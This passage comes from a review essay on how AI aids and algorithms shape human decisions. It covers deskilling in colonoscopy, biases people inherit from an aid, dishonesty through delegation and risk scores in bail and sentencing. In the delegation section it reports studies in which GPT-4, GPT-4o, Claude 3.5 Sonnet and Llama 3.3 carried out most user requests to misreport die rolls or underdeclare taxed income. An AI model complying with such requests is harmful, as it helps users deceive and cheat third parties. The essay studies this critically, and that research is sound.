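The recruiters kept their aids to the end of the experiment, so their results don't show how people work when they lose an aid they are used to. The best-known evidence on this comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. In a colonoscopy, they look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A detection aid marks possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least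 one adenoma. A higher rate reduces patients' risk of later developing and dying from bowel cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such an aid. They compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before it came into routine use with those from the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). This is a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill through using AI.

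Budzyń and colleagues suggested that clinicians who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused when they work without it. But a detection rate measures only how often doctors found something, so the doctors in Poland might have cared as much as ever and lost some of their skill at scanning the bowel without prompts. They might also have stayed the same while something else changed.

Nobody assigned patients or doctors to the two periods at random, so a change in the patients, the season or some longer trend could explain the fall. If doctors tended to use the aid for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer. A heavier workload could also have lowered the rate by making doctors hurry. The fall remained after statistical adjustment for other factors, but researchers can adjust only for what they have recorded.

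Norwegian data give some idea of how much the mix of patients would have had to change to explain the Polish result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, counted how often doctors found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 mm across. Before and during use of the aid, doctors found one in about 56% of patients having check-ups after an earlier polyp or cancer, and in about 30% of patients who came because of symptoms. To lower the overall rate by six points, about 22 of every 100 patients would have had to come because of symptoms instead of for these check-ups. In Norway, only about 12% of patients came for these check-ups. If the Polish clinics were similar, a change in why patients came is unlikely to explain the whole result by itself, but several smaller changes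 together might.

Pedersen and colleagues also tested directly whether doctors get worse after using an aid. In their trial, 13 endoscopists did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an aid, then with one, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
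| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The aid helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was gone, neither group's results differed significantly from its results before the aid. Three of the experienced doctors found polyps more often than before, and three found them less often.

The results don't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. For the inexperienced doctors, an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last series, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last series.

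In the Polish study, doctors were still using the aid for some patients when their unaided work got worse, whereas doctors in the Norwegian study had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once the aid is gone. This would fit a change in habits of attention better than a lasting change in what doctors value.

Another possible reason the experienced Norwegians didn't get worse is that they never came to rely on the aid, so they had nothing to relearn when it was taken away. The aid had made no measurable difference to them even while it was on, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing.

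Other studies have found no harm, or even a benefit. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and co-authors in which unaided detection rates did not fall in the three years after an aid was introduced, although the doctors may have improved with practice in that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who had learned with an aid did better in later colonoscopies than those who had learned without one. But they studied only six endoscopists, and used existing records instead of assigning trainees to the two kinds of training.

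The Polish result is therefore a good reason to look for a loss of skill, but weak evidence that one occurred and weaker still that doctors lost motivation. Measures of where doctors look would help. Troya and co-authors, whom Pedersen and colleagues cite, found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had an aid, so they may have been searching less of the screen. On the other hand, both groups of doctors in Norway took longer to withdraw the camera while they had the aid, which is not what one would expect if they had stopped trying. (The figures on time are incomplete, because they leave out many examinations in which the doctor removed or sampled tissue.)

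An experiment could separate skill from motivation by giving some doctors an extra reason to do well without the aid, such as an audit of their detection rates. If they quickly returned to their old rate, they had probably kept the skill but stopped using it fully. If the audit made no difference, a loss of skill would be more likely.

### Errors that remain after a biased aid has gone

A person may also learn something false from an aid and go on believing it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with students and people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half, it was positive if it had more light cells.

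Some participants had an aid that labelled each sample positive or negative. In the first version of the task, the aid was right about every sample except those with 40% dark cells, which it always labelled positive even though they were negative under the rule. Participants saw the sample and the label together, so they had the information they needed to notice the mistake.

In the second experiment, participants with the aid misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for participants without it. Both groups then classified another 25 samples unaided. Those who had used the aid still misclassified 18% of the samples it used to get wrong, compared with 5% for the others. In a third experiment, the error rate of participants who had used the aid fell only from 37% to 33% when it was removed.

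Practising without the aid first didn't protect people from its mistakes. Another group in the third experiment began without the aid and misclassified only 7% of these samples, but their error rate also rose to 37% once they had it. About four in five participants in this experiment said they had noticed that the aid made mistakes.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. Participants may have needed time to get back into the habit of looking carefully, or they may have learned a new rule from the aid. The pattern of errors favours the second explanation. A sample with 60% dark cells is about as hard to judge as one with 40%, so people who weren't looking carefully should have misclassified both kinds. After losing the aid, participants misclassified only 1% or 2% of the samples with 60% dark cells. They seem to have adopted the aid's threshold between positive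 and negative.

They also applied the new line to samples they had not seen before. When exactly half the cells were dark, the rule did not determine a label, and participants who had used the aid were more likely than the others to choose the label that matched the aid's bias.

Someone who has learned the wrong rule can care a great deal about getting the answer right, look closely, and still get it wrong, because the rule has changed which features of the case she treats as important. These participants were not doctors, though, and had known the original rule for only a few minutes. They may reasonably have wondered whether an aid that was right about everything else was right about this too. The unaided part of the experiment immediately followed the aided part, so it can't show whether the errors would have lasted until the next day.

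Warnings about an aid's errors seem to reduce people's mistakes but not eliminate them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told one group of participants that 20% of the aid's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third nothing about its accuracy. While they had the aid, the groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively, of the samples it got wrong. After the aid was removed, the figures were 7%, 13% and 19%, but these differences between groups were not statistically significant.

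The participants who heard nothing about the aid's accuracy followed its bad advice most often, but they also gave the best estimate of how often it was wrong. Their estimate was 22%, and the true figure was about 17%. In another of these experiments, a general warning that AI can make mistakes reduced the errors people picked up from the aid, but warned people who had used the aid still made more errors than people who had worked without the aid.

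Suppose the caseworker's software had wrongly treated a change of clinic as a sign of a false claim. She might keep refusing people who had changed clinics even after the office switched the software off.

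## Dishonest reporting when people delegate a die-roll task to a machine

The pilots, recruiters and endoscopists in these experiments had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, so we can't tell from their mistakes whether a machine makes it easier for people to do something they know is wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people a small reason to cheat and let some of them do it through a machine. The participants were delegating rather than deferring, because they told the machine what to do instead of accepting its advice.

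### Reporting through a machine

Each participant saw ten rolls of a die, reported the numbers, and earned their reported total in cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a six earned 60. Researchers have used versions of this task in hundreds of studies, and cheating in it predicts dishonesty outside the lab, such as fare-dodging. In the original version, nobody else sees the die. In this study, it appeared on the participant's screen, which tends to make people more honest, presumably because they know someone could check.

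In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to four groups. One group reported the die rolls themselves. The other three had to let a machine report for them, and each instructed it differently. One wrote rules stating which number the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls. Another chose one of three sets of example reports to train it on: one honest, one with some reports too high, and one with every report a six. The final group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

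Study 2 repeated this with 801 people, but those who were offered a machine could report the rolls themselves instead. The table shows how many people were completely honest, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The Study 2 figures for the machine conditions cover only people who chose to use the machine.

| How the person reported | Honest (approx.) | Study 1 interval | Study 2 interval |
|---|---|---|---|
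| Without a machine | 95% | (90–98) | (93–99) |
| By writing rules | 75% | (67–81) | (67–84) |
| By choosing training data | 50% | (43–60) | (37–58) |
| By setting a dial | 15% | (8–19) | (10–25) |

In Study 2, about half of the people chose the machine, whether they had to instruct it with rules, training data or a dial setting. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to choose it when they could instruct it vaguely. If the dial gave people an excuse to cheat, they used the excuse once they had it but didn't choose the machine more often to get it.

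### How a vague instruction could make cheating easier

The researchers' explanation is that vague instructions make cheating easier by reducing the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as having done wrong. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has spelled out a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the details to the machine and can tell herself that she never asked it to lie.

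Köbis and colleagues give no formula for this, but a simple one fits their account. Always reporting a six earns a person 25 cents more than the truth. Let m be what it would cost her, in cents, to see herself as having plainly lied, and let s be the share of that cost she feels when she cheats in a particular way. She cheats when

25 > s × m.

Suppose m = 60. When she reports the rolls herself, s = 1, and she is honest because 60 is more than 25. If the dial lowers s to 0.4, the cost she feels falls to 24 cents, which is less than 25, so she cheats. The dial makes her feel less like a liar, even though she minds being one as much as before.

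This account doesn't easily explain the results for people who wrote rules for the machine. They had to spell out any lie, so the researchers expected their honesty to change little, but it was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reported for themselves. Having a machine make the report may distance people from the lie, even when their instructions are explicit. Or the gap may arise because people who report for themselves must lie again at each roll, with the true number on the screen, while people who write rules decide once. Researchers could test which explanation is right by asking people to write the same rules and then follow them by hand.

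When the researchers asked a separate group to predict the machine's behaviour after training on each set of examples, the most common prediction was right. This suggests that people who chose the training data were not simply unsure what the machine would do. If choosing the data gave them an excuse, it was that they did not have to say what they wanted.

The researchers also asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, but found no clear interpretation of the answers. They therefore infer from the cheating that delegating made dishonesty less morally uncomfortable, but the cheating could have other explanations.

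### Whether the dial gave permission

One such explanation is that participants took the dial as a sign that profit-seeking was allowed. The experimenters had built a machine with a setting for maximum profit, so a participant might reasonably have concluded that they didn't mind if she used it. People who reported the rolls themselves were offered no such setting. If this explanation is right, a participant with the dial didn't need an excuse, because she didn't think she was doing anything wrong.

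The results were similar when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit". This shows the effect doesn't depend on the exact words, but the new labels also present profit as a legitimate priority. A better test would give people who report for themselves a similar choice between accuracy and profit.

A later study gives some evidence that permission isn't the whole explanation. Its participants watched short videos that included examples of partial and full cheating before writing instructions in their own words. They therefore knew the researchers regarded cheating as possible, but only about a quarter asked for it. Still, an example in a video probably feels less like permission than a setting on the machine does.

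The dial also offered more ways to be dishonest. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so random choice would have made about 14% of people honest, almost exactly the 15% observed. With three sets of training data, random choice would have made 33% honest. But people did not choose at random. Between a third and a half of those who were dishonest with the dial cheated as much as possible, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, an announcement from the lead researchers' institute, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Random choice among the six dishonest positions would have led only one in six to do so. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people. But setting the dial even one step away from accuracy counted as dishonest, so the 15% figure does not mean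 that 85% wanted to cheat on a large scale.

### Asking a person or a machine to cheat

People can't normally instruct each other with a dial, so to compare human and machine agents fairly, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary English, once for a person and once for a chatbot. The participants later said which numbers they had wanted the agent to report.

About 25% of the instructions were dishonest by this measure, with no significant difference between those written for machines and those written for people (p = 0.12). Independent readers judged about 40% of the instructions dishonest, but they also saw no difference between the two kinds. Because everyone wrote both, some people may have copied their first instruction to be consistent, which would hide a difference. Even so, the finding gives little support to a remark by Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead authors,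 in the institute's announcement. She says that AI can induce people to request behaviour that they wouldn't engage in themselves, "nor potentially request from other humans".

The large difference was in how often the agents complied with requests to cheat. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions, without telling them whether each one was written for a person or a machine. These people could earn up to 50 cents by reporting the numbers the instruction's writer had wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. They still complied with 42% of requests to cheat fully, while the language model GPT-4 complied with 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

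In a further test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. All three still usually cheated when the researchers added a reminder that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity". The most effective warning was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that expressly forbade misreporting the die roll, but a user who wants the machine to cheat is unlikely to add one.

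The researchers ran these tests in December 2024 and January 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four, so the compliance rates may be out of date. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that language models become more honest the longer they reason, which might make models that reason at length less compliant, but the finding may not extend to refusing a user who asks them to lie. By contrast, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonesty will increase as people delegate more, because developers design AI systems to please their users.

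If the compliance gap persists, machines could increase dishonesty without changing anyone's motives. A manager in the welfare office who wants to refuse valid claims needs caseworkers to go along with it, and some will object on moral grounds. If he can give the job to software that complies, he no longer needs their cooperation.

### Declaring income for tax

The die-roll task has no obvious victim, so Köbis and colleagues ran a similar study about tax. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income. The declared amount was subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, so if participants declared less than they earned, they kept more and the charity received less. Participants declared their income themselves and also wrote instructions for a person and for a machine to declare it.

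This time, people did ask machines to cheat slightly more than they asked other people to. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%. The difference was statistically significant, but independent readers could not detect it in the instructions. The researchers point out that even two percentage points could matter a great deal across a whole tax system. They excluded 257 of the 993 people recruited, whose instructions made no sense, usually because they had misunderstood the task.

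Human agents again complied less often than GPT-4 with requests to declare nothing (26% of cases, against 61%). But they were no more likely to be fully honest, as both declared the full income in 35% of cases. Instead, the human agents often declared part of it (39%, against 4% for GPT-4). Some may have been trying to compromise between the request and their consciences. Others may have misread the instruction, since they were trying to guess how much the writer wanted to declare.

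### A change of motive or a better excuse

The simplest reading of these results is that people already wanted the extra money, and the machine made them more comfortable taking it. On this reading, s fell in the formula and m stayed the same. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past reports. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. People who choose an agent for its record of lying apparently want dishonest reports, and may feel more comfortable getting them from a machine.

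If delegating reduced m, people should also be less honest when they later act for themselves. The tax study is a rough test of this, because participants declared their own income and instructed the two agents in random order. The researchers found no effect of order, so there is no sign that people who had just delegated cared less about honesty. However, the study took place in a single session and used written instructions, which produced far less cheating than the dial.

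In both studies with written instructions, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. That would be surprising if they had come to value the machine as a way of avoiding guilt.

The experiments suggest that how responsible a person feels can depend on how she gives an instruction. The manager in the welfare office might be too ashamed to tell a caseworker to refuse people who can't work, yet be comfortable setting new software to "minimise overpayments". The experiments don't support the claim that repeated use of an algorithm weakens a person's concern for what is right.

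### Selfish choices through human agents

People also delegate to other people in this way. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with someone or hired an agent to decide. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. One explanation is that people who delegate feel less responsible, while agents feel they are only carrying out orders. These agents seem to have been more compliant than those in the die-roll study, perhaps because they depended on being hired.

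In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how much blame a person escapes by delegating. They put students in groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points equally, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, giving 9 each to herself and the second player and 1 each to the other two. She could also hand the choice to the second player. One of the other two players could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group.

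First players who chose the unfair division themselves lost an average of 4.27 points as punishment. When they handed the choice to a second player who then chose unfairly, they lost only 1.31, while the second player lost 3.96. The punishers therefore mostly punished the person who made the final choice, even though the first player could have guaranteed a fair division.

The first players took advantage of this. When the others could punish them, 56% delegated, compared with 17% when there was no punishment. Delegating was also the most profitable choice. When a different group of students played ten rounds, they delegated more often in the second half (66%) than in the first (53%). But 66% of first players who could delegate and faced no punishment chose the unfair division themselves. This suggests that they delegated mainly to avoid other people's anger. If they had wanted to protect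 their opinion of themselves, delegation should have been attractive even without punishment.

In another version, the first player could leave the choice to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair division. When it did, she still took most of the blame, losing 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 if she had chosen that division herself. Delegating therefore gave her some protection, even though the die had no intentions.

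### Whether machines take the blame

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested how people judge someone who delegates a task to a machine. At a German university, 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles. Each then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's payment. For about half of them the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

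Participants then judged the person who had made this decision for them, by adding or deducting up to 40 units of the experiment's currency (worth €4). They stated in advance what they would do for each combination of choice and outcome. The table shows the average amount they added when the answer was wrong.

| Agent available | Person used own answer | Person delegated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
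| Human | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.559 |
| Machine | 8.53 | 12.96 | 0.041 |

Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person, but their evidence for the difference is weak. When the answer was wrong, people who had delegated to a machine earned 4.43 units more than people who had made the mistake themselves, and people who had delegated to a human earned 0.97 more. The researchers report no test of whether those two gains differ, and a p-value of 0.041 from a small experiment is only modest evidence that the first gain is real. When the answer was right, people who had delegated to either a machine or a person got about as much credit as those who had done the work themselves.

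In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the first players escaped most of the blame by delegating to a second player, who then chose to be unfair. The human agents in this experiment had only got a puzzle wrong, which may be why the finding about them seems to contradict Bartling and Fischbacher's. Because there was little wrongdoing to blame anyone for, this experiment can't show whether someone who used a machine to cheat would be blamed less.

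It also provides little evidence about how guilty people themselves feel. Feier and colleagues cite an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people who shared a selfish decision with a machine didn't report feeling significantly more or less guilty or responsible than people who shared it with another person.

The participants in the puzzle experiment don't seem to have delegated to avoid blame. They used the machine more often than the human agent (56% against 46%), but chance could easily explain the gap. The number of mistakes they thought they had made predicted their choice, so they apparently delegated when they expected the agent to do better for the person whose payment was at stake. But they made the choice only once. A caseworker who found over several years that nobody blamed her for the software's mistakes might learn to use it to avoid blame, much as Bartling and Fischbacher's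 players learned to delegate over ten rounds.

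## How risk scores change the weighing of harms in bail decisions

The standard defence of risk scores is that a score improves a judge's estimate of how likely a defendant is to offend without changing her decision threshold, the level of risk above which she detains him. Green and Chen tested this claim with members of the public in place of judges.

### Bail and loan decisions by members of the public

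Green and Chen analysed results from 2,140 people they recruited online in the United States. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applications for government home-improvement loans. Both tasks involve a trade-off. Jailing defendants prevents some crimes and missed court dates but takes away their liberty, and refusing loans prevents defaults but withholds help from people on low incomes. The instructions explained both sides of each trade-off.

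The researchers took 300 defendants and 300 loan applicants from real records and built a risk score for each task, about as accurate as those already in use. Each score was a percentage, with no recommendation. A quarter of the participants each estimated the risk posed by 40 people, with or without the score. The researchers used the averages of these estimates as a proxy for the beliefs of the other participants, who each made decisions about 30 people.

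The score made people's risk estimates more accurate. The average estimate fell slightly for defendants, from 40.6% to 38.9%, and steeply for loan applicants, from 38.5% to 24.3%. (About 15% of these applicants had defaulted.) But the score changed more than people's estimates. The table, which comes from the researchers' statistical model, shows that people treated the same estimated risk, such as 30%, differently when they saw a score.

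| Estimated risk | Detained, no score | Detained, with score | Loan refused, no score | Loan refused, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

Participants who saw the score were more likely to refuse a loan at every level of risk. In bail decisions, they were more lenient with low-risk defendants and harsher with high-risk ones.

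Green and Chen simulated decisions about more than 4,000 other defendants and a similar number of loan applicants to see how this changed the overall results. If the score had changed only people's estimates of risk, loan refusals would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9%. Because people also responded differently to risk, refusals rose to 23.2%, one percentage point higher than with no score. The paper's headline figure, a reduction in aid of 8.3 percentage points, is the difference between 14.9% and 23.2%.

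The changed response to risk lowered detention for both groups, by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, so the gap between them grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Black defendants in these records had more arrests and missed court dates while awaiting trial, so giving risk more weight will tend to widen the gap even if nobody treats race differently. A summary that mentions only the gap leaves out the fall in detention for both groups.

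### Whether the threshold moved

The level of risk at which participants were evenly split roughly indicates their threshold. For loans, it was about 69% without the score and 53% with it. In the formula p > W/(W + L), W is now the weight on refusing someone who would have repaid, and L is the weight on lending to someone who defaults. People without the score therefore acted as if a wrongful refusal were about 2.2 times as bad as a default, and people with it acted as if it were about 1.1 times as bad. These figures are rough because, with the score, nearly all applicants had an estimated risk below 46%, and the 53% threshold comes from extending the curve beyond that range.

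For bail, the risk threshold for detention hardly moved (from about 46% to about 45%), but decisions depended more sharply on which side of it a defendant fell. Green and Chen take this as a sign that people gave risk more weight, but it could happen without any change in how they weighed the harms. People's estimates of the same defendant's risk typically had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Suppose everyone detains defendants whose risk they estimate to be above 45%, and estimates follow a bell curve. If the average estimate for a defendant is 30%, about 25% of people will detain him. If seeing the score reduces the standard deviation to 15 points, that share falls to 16%. For a defendant whose average estimate is 60%, the share rises from 75% to 84%. This is close to the pattern in the experiment, although nobody in the example has changed their threshold.

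Narrower disagreement can't explain the loan results, since it would have reduced refusals for most applicants. But the analysis would have shown a lower threshold even if the people deciding on loans had ignored the score and kept the same threshold, because their refusals would have stayed the same while the other group's estimates fell. Refusals did stay about the same, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it.

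Green and Chen answer that, among applicants whose estimated risk fell when people saw the score, almost half had a higher chance of refusal. They think it implausible that the score lowered one group's estimates and raised the other's. But chance alone would have produced roughly that split if deciders had ignored the score. A better answer is that refusals followed the score to some extent. If the score lowered one applicant's estimated risk by ten points more than another's, his chance of refusal typically fell by about four points relative to the other's. So the deciders apparently used the score to compare applicants, without recognizing that most applicants were safer than they had thought. They may have become more cautious, or they may have held a belief about risk that the other group's estimates failed to capture.

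Participants who saw the score didn't report caring more about risk. When asked to divide 100 points among the goals of lending, those who had seen the score gave 39 to the likelihood of repayment, and those who hadn't gave 41. The results for bail were similar. Participants with the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. If the score did change how they weighed the harms, they seem not to have noticed, and they hadn't come to endorse the new weighting.

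### A recommendation to release as cover for the judge

Unlike these participants, judges have to consider that they could be blamed if a defendant they release kills someone. This may explain why recommendations made judges in Kentucky more lenient.

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In the version Albright studied, defendants with up to 5 points counted as low risk, those with 6 to 13 as moderate, and those with 14 or more as high. Judges heard only the risk level. The June 2011 law recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, only for low- and moderate-risk defendants. She can therefore use high-risk defendants as a comparison group.

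Her data cover about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013. The law also told police to stop arresting people for some minor offences, so she left those offences out. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got lenient bail rose from 31% to about 46%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

Some of that increase could have come from judges who began to hear risk levels only when the law required it. To exclude this part, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cutoff between 13 and 14 points.

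1. After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. They had the recommendation, but they also had a better risk label and fewer of them had felony convictions.
2. Before the law, when only the label and the convictions differed, the gap was 6.5 points. The recommendation therefore seems to account for 12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 points.
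3. At the line between low and moderate risk, the recommendation was the same on both sides, so only the label could matter. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. This suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9).
4. If so, a fifth of the effect of the "high" label was new, and has to come off the 6.2 points. That effect can't be more than 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points, so the recommendation added between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

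Only 16% of defendants just above the line got lenient bail, so this is an increase of roughly 30% to 40%. The estimate of 80% is uncertain because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. But lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk points, and judges could probably have recognised that these people were low-risk without the software.

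Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame for their mistakes. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see her mistake, but she can share the blame if the legislature recommended release. She needs no such protection when she jails someone harmless, because nobody will ever see what he would have done outside.

In the formula, L measures how much the judge minds releasing someone who then offends, because of both the harm to the victim and the blame she receives. With W = 3 and L = 2, she detains defendants whose risk is above 0.60. If one unit of L is fear of blame and the recommendation removes it, her threshold rises to 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and she releases a defendant with a risk of 0.70 whom she would previously have jailed, even though she cares as much about the victim as before. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*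 describes the effect as working "through preferences as well as predictions", but economists count wanting to keep one's job as a preference, so what the judge thinks matters may not have changed.

Risk scores may have kept people out of jail in Kentucky by making judges feel less responsible for their decisions, which is usually the worrying effect of deferring to an algorithm. If fear of blame had been making judges too harsh, the protection of a score would have brought their decisions closer to what they thought was right. It could also have made them careless about releasing dangerous people. We can't determine which happened from the data, because nobody recorded what the judges would have done without fear of blame.

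The direction of the effect depends on where officials set the cutoff. With the cutoff at 14 points, about 90% of defendants qualified for a lenient bail recommendation, although judges had been giving lenient bail to only 32%. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. With the same risk scores and a cutoff of 2 points, the state would have recommended money bail more often than judges had been setting it.

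### Other explanations for the Kentucky result

The evidence that risk scores give judges cover from blame is mostly indirect. Albright quotes a report that judges in New York "routinely stated" that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man committed a deadly crime after a prosecutor's office had sought low bail for him, and the prosecutor faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. These examples show that people argue about blame in this way, but they do not show that concern about blame drove 131,000 decisions in Kentucky.

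The judges might have thought they ought to do what the legislature asked. In that case, the recommendation changed the reasons they acted on, and the algorithm was incidental. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, a much older kind of recommendation, which found that judges' sentences shifted even when someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. People evidently follow official recommendations that have little to do with software.

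Elections provide better evidence that blame matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges followed recommendations to detain more often just before a vote, with little change in how many defendants offended or missed court. A judge who releases someone against such a recommendation is easier to blame than one who had no recommendation, so she has more reason to detain him near an election. Blame could explain both the leniency in Kentucky and the harshness before elections. A direct test would be whether Kentucky's recommendation had more effect on judges about to face voters.

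A risk score can also give cover to a judge who has already decided to be harsh. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, studied pretrial hearings in American criminal courts and found that judges invoked the scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who mentions the score only when it supports her isn't deferring to it, because she would have made the same decision without it. The score may still make her decision easier to defend, and perhaps to live with.

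### Judges who stopped following the recommendation

Even in the two years that Albright studied, Kentucky's judges followed the recommendation less than half the time. The rate rose 15 points, from 31% to about 46%, so judges still required money in about 54% of the cases in which the law recommended against it.

Stevenson, who studied the law first, found that the effect didn't last. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, and that more than half of this increase had disappeared by early 2016. Albright's data end in June 2013, just before Kentucky replaced the scoring system, so her estimate doesn't cover the years in which most of the effect was lost.

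In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac conclude that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on the number of people incarcerated. This is compatible with Albright's result, because waiving money bail doesn't reduce the jail population if the defendants could have paid it anyway. The brief also reports very large differences between judges in how closely they followed the recommendations.

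Kentucky judges relied on the recommendations less as the years passed. This counts against the worry that following recommendations gradually weakens judges' own habits of judgment, which should have made them rely on the recommendations more. The decline is also hard to explain if the recommendations gave judges cover, since the law kept recommending release. Perhaps judges found that the recommendation protected them less than they had hoped, or a new group of judges cared less about it. Or the early enthusiasm for the new law may have worn off.

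Judges' use of discretion seems to have affected racial disparities. In an earlier version of her paper, Albright reports that the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants grew even among those with identical scores. Higher scores for Black defendants can't explain this, though they can explain the gap in Green and Chen's simulation. Such a gap could arise even if each judge treated defendants with the same score alike, if the judges who followed the recommendation more often had more white defendants. But *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) summarises research in which judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants and penalised Black and Latino ones, so individual decisions may be part of the problem.

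### Young offenders in Virginia

Virginia gave its judges risk scores to help them sentence people convicted of felonies, rather than to decide bail. In a 2019 talk on *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Doleac reported that offenders who scored just above the cutoff for "low risk" were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it. Since people on either side of the cutoff are otherwise much alike, the label itself probably caused the difference.

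But judges also systematically departed from the recommendations by being lenient with young offenders, who are more likely than older ones to reoffend, according to a 2019 working paper by Stevenson and Doleac. The paper also reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) finds no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration, and describes the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

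Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. In the formula, a judge who agrees has a higher W, and so a higher threshold, for a 19-year-old than for a 40-year-old. She can fully believe the 19-year-old's score and still keep him out of prison. This is some of the best evidence that professionals can use an algorithm for years without giving up a goal it leaves out.

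Judges may have other reasons to depart from a score. In *Judging Risk*, which includes a survey of Virginia judges, Garrett and Monahan (2020) discuss the possibility that a lack of treatment resources explains some of the variation. A judge who agrees with a recommendation to send an offender to a drug programme can't follow it if her county doesn't have one.

The same difficulty affects studies that rate judges' overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. This is strong evidence against the idea that judges override because they notice something useful about a defendant's risk. But if a judge releases a young mother because she would lose custody of her child in jail, a measure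 based on misconduct counts only the risk of releasing her. Bail judges are legally supposed to be concerned with court appearance and public safety, so this defence of overrides is weaker for them than for sentencing judges.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

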